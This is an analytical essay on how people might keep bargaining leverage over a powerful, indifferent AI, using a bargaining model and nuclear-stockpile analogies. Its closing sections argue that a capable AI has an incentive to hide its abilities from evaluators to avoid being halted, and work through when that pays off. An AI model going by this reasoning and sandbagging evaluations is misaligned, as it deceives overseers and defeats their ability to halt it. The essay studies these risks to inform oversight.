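People could keep every skill they have today and still lose bargaining power. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people concedes resources to them because it needs what they supply and because they could harm it. Suppose it would lose 10% of its output without human workers, and another 5% in a conflict. It would then give people up to 15% of the resources rather than let bargaining fail. Once machines can do all the work, only the potential loss from conflict remains, so the limit falls to 5%.

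Whether 5% is enough depends on how much people need to be as well off as they were before AI. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, people whose technology gets 25 times as much out of each unit of resources need only 4% of what they had before. So a threat worth 5 against an output of 100 is just enough. If the AI's output doubles every year and the threat doesn't grow, after five years it is worth 5 out of 3,200, or about 0.16%.

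The threat might grow, however. Published methods and saved weights would remain available after the people who developed them retire, and cheaper chips and better training methods would let people build a stronger rival for the same money. Similarly, the NNSA doubted in 2000 that it could show a substitute for Fogbank would work, but by 2007 its computer models had improved enough to make one look realistic. For another weapon, the B61 bomb, the agency failed to manufacture a replacement material and instead took the original from bombs it was dismantling. A saved model could likewise spare people from relearning how to train one from scratch, though it would be no stronger than when they saved it.

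The table shows how an initial threat of 5 would change over five years under different assumptions, all of them invented.

| What happens each year | Value of the threat after five years | Share of the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5 | 0.16% |
| Fading skills reduce it by a fifth | 1.6 | 0.05% |
| Better chips and methods increase it by half | 38 | 1.2% |
| Both of these happen | 12 | 0.39% |
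| It doubles, like the AI's output | 160 | 5% |

If people still need 4%, only the last row is enough. If their own technology also halves the resources they need every year, they need only 0.125% after five years, and every row is enough except the one where skills fade and nothing else improves. Mohseni doubts that needs can keep shrinking like this, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

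It is hard to say which row is most realistic. Training methods have improved quickly, which favors the third row or even the last. But much of that improvement came from frontier research, which a promise not to build a rival might ban, while the AI would keep doing its own research in private. People would get cheaper chips only if someone still sold chips to them. If both sides keep the promise, the fourth row seems to me the natural guess, with people gaining in absolute terms but falling far behind.

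Having enough leverage doesn't guarantee a good deal. In Mohseni's model, if the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, people who would lose 30% of their pre-AI well-being in a conflict might have to settle for about 70% of it.

### Ways to keep the skill, and whether they count as cheating

The cheapest way to slow the loss is to keep an archive. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and teaches weapons knowledge, including the work of its National Security Research Center. An archive of AI training should hold raw data, failed runs and the exact software people used, as well as finished papers and clean code, because nobody can be sure in advance which detail will prove essential, as the impurity in Fogbank did. The best test of an archive would be to have newcomers rebuild an old model from it while the original engineers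 were still around to explain what was missing.

Training programs would preserve more of the tacit knowledge. Teams could regularly train small models without help from AI, much as the NNSA used its pilot plant, where the agency learned that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of Fogbank. But the full-scale plant still produced bad batches, and small training runs would also miss problems that appear only on thousands of chips. Training only a few hundred specialists would create another risk. In Mohseni's model, leverage belongs to whoever controls what the AI can't get elsewhere, so the AI might make a deal with the specialists and give everyone else nothing.

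People could also reserve some hardware, ideally locked up with an independent custodian. Without that hardware, a well-trained team might have to wait years for new chip factories.

Keeping archives, teams or locked chips would break a promise to give up the ability to train a rival AI, but not a promise only to refrain from training one. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes the more demanding view of disarmament, in which making it irreversible means unravelling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, including its tacit knowledge. An AI that took this view would consider disarmament incomplete as long as people kept a practice team.

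Nuclear testing offers a more tolerant precedent. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it openly pays scientists to maintain the skills and warheads it would need to resume testing. Other governments don't generally treat this as a broken promise. They have less reason to worry than a dominant AI would, since they already live with American nuclear weapons, whereas the AI would be trying to prevent its first serious rival.

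The AI would probably object least to an archive and most to reserved chips. A practice team falls in between, because it looks just like the early stage of a secret project. People could reduce the suspicion by declaring the team in the original agreement, limiting the size of its runs and letting the AI watch. However, the AI would then know exactly whom to target. Keeping the team in practice and the chips locked up would suit people best, because someone would notice if chips went missing in peacetime.

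The AI might have a reason to allow some of this. People who expected to lose the ability to build a rival within five years would be tempted to use it before then, like any declining side in Fearon's model, while people who expected to keep it for fifty years could wait. An AI worried about a secret project might therefore prefer people whose skills weren't fading. But if it was confident of catching any such project, it would do better to let the skills fade.

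### Getting commitments while people can still stop the AI

All these measures only slow the loss, which makes Mohseni's advice to bind the AI to future terms early more urgent. In an invented example, people get 10 today and the AI gets 40. If the AI keeps improving, it will get 194 and people will get 6, because by then they will be too weak to demand more. Since 10 is better than 6, people will halt its progress while they still can. Both sides would prefer to let the AI keep improving and then split the gains so that people get 20 and the AI gets 180, but the AI can't be trusted to hand over the 20 once nobody can stop it. Both sides would gain from a device that bound the AI to do so, but only while people can still halt it.

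People also have to know when that moment is approaching. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. In the example, being allowed to continue is worth 154 more to the AI than being halted. If evaluators would catch it hiding 30% of the time, hiding is worthwhile as long as its drawbacks for the AI total less than 0.7 × 154, or about 108. Test results would then look reassuring when people most needed a warning.

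For this reason, Mohseni recommends that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone, and that people should also track how much of what AI systems need still requires humans. People could also measure how much they still need AI by regularly trying to train a model without its help. An AI could fake a poor score on its own tests, but it would be harder for it to hide that a human team had taken twice as long as the year before.
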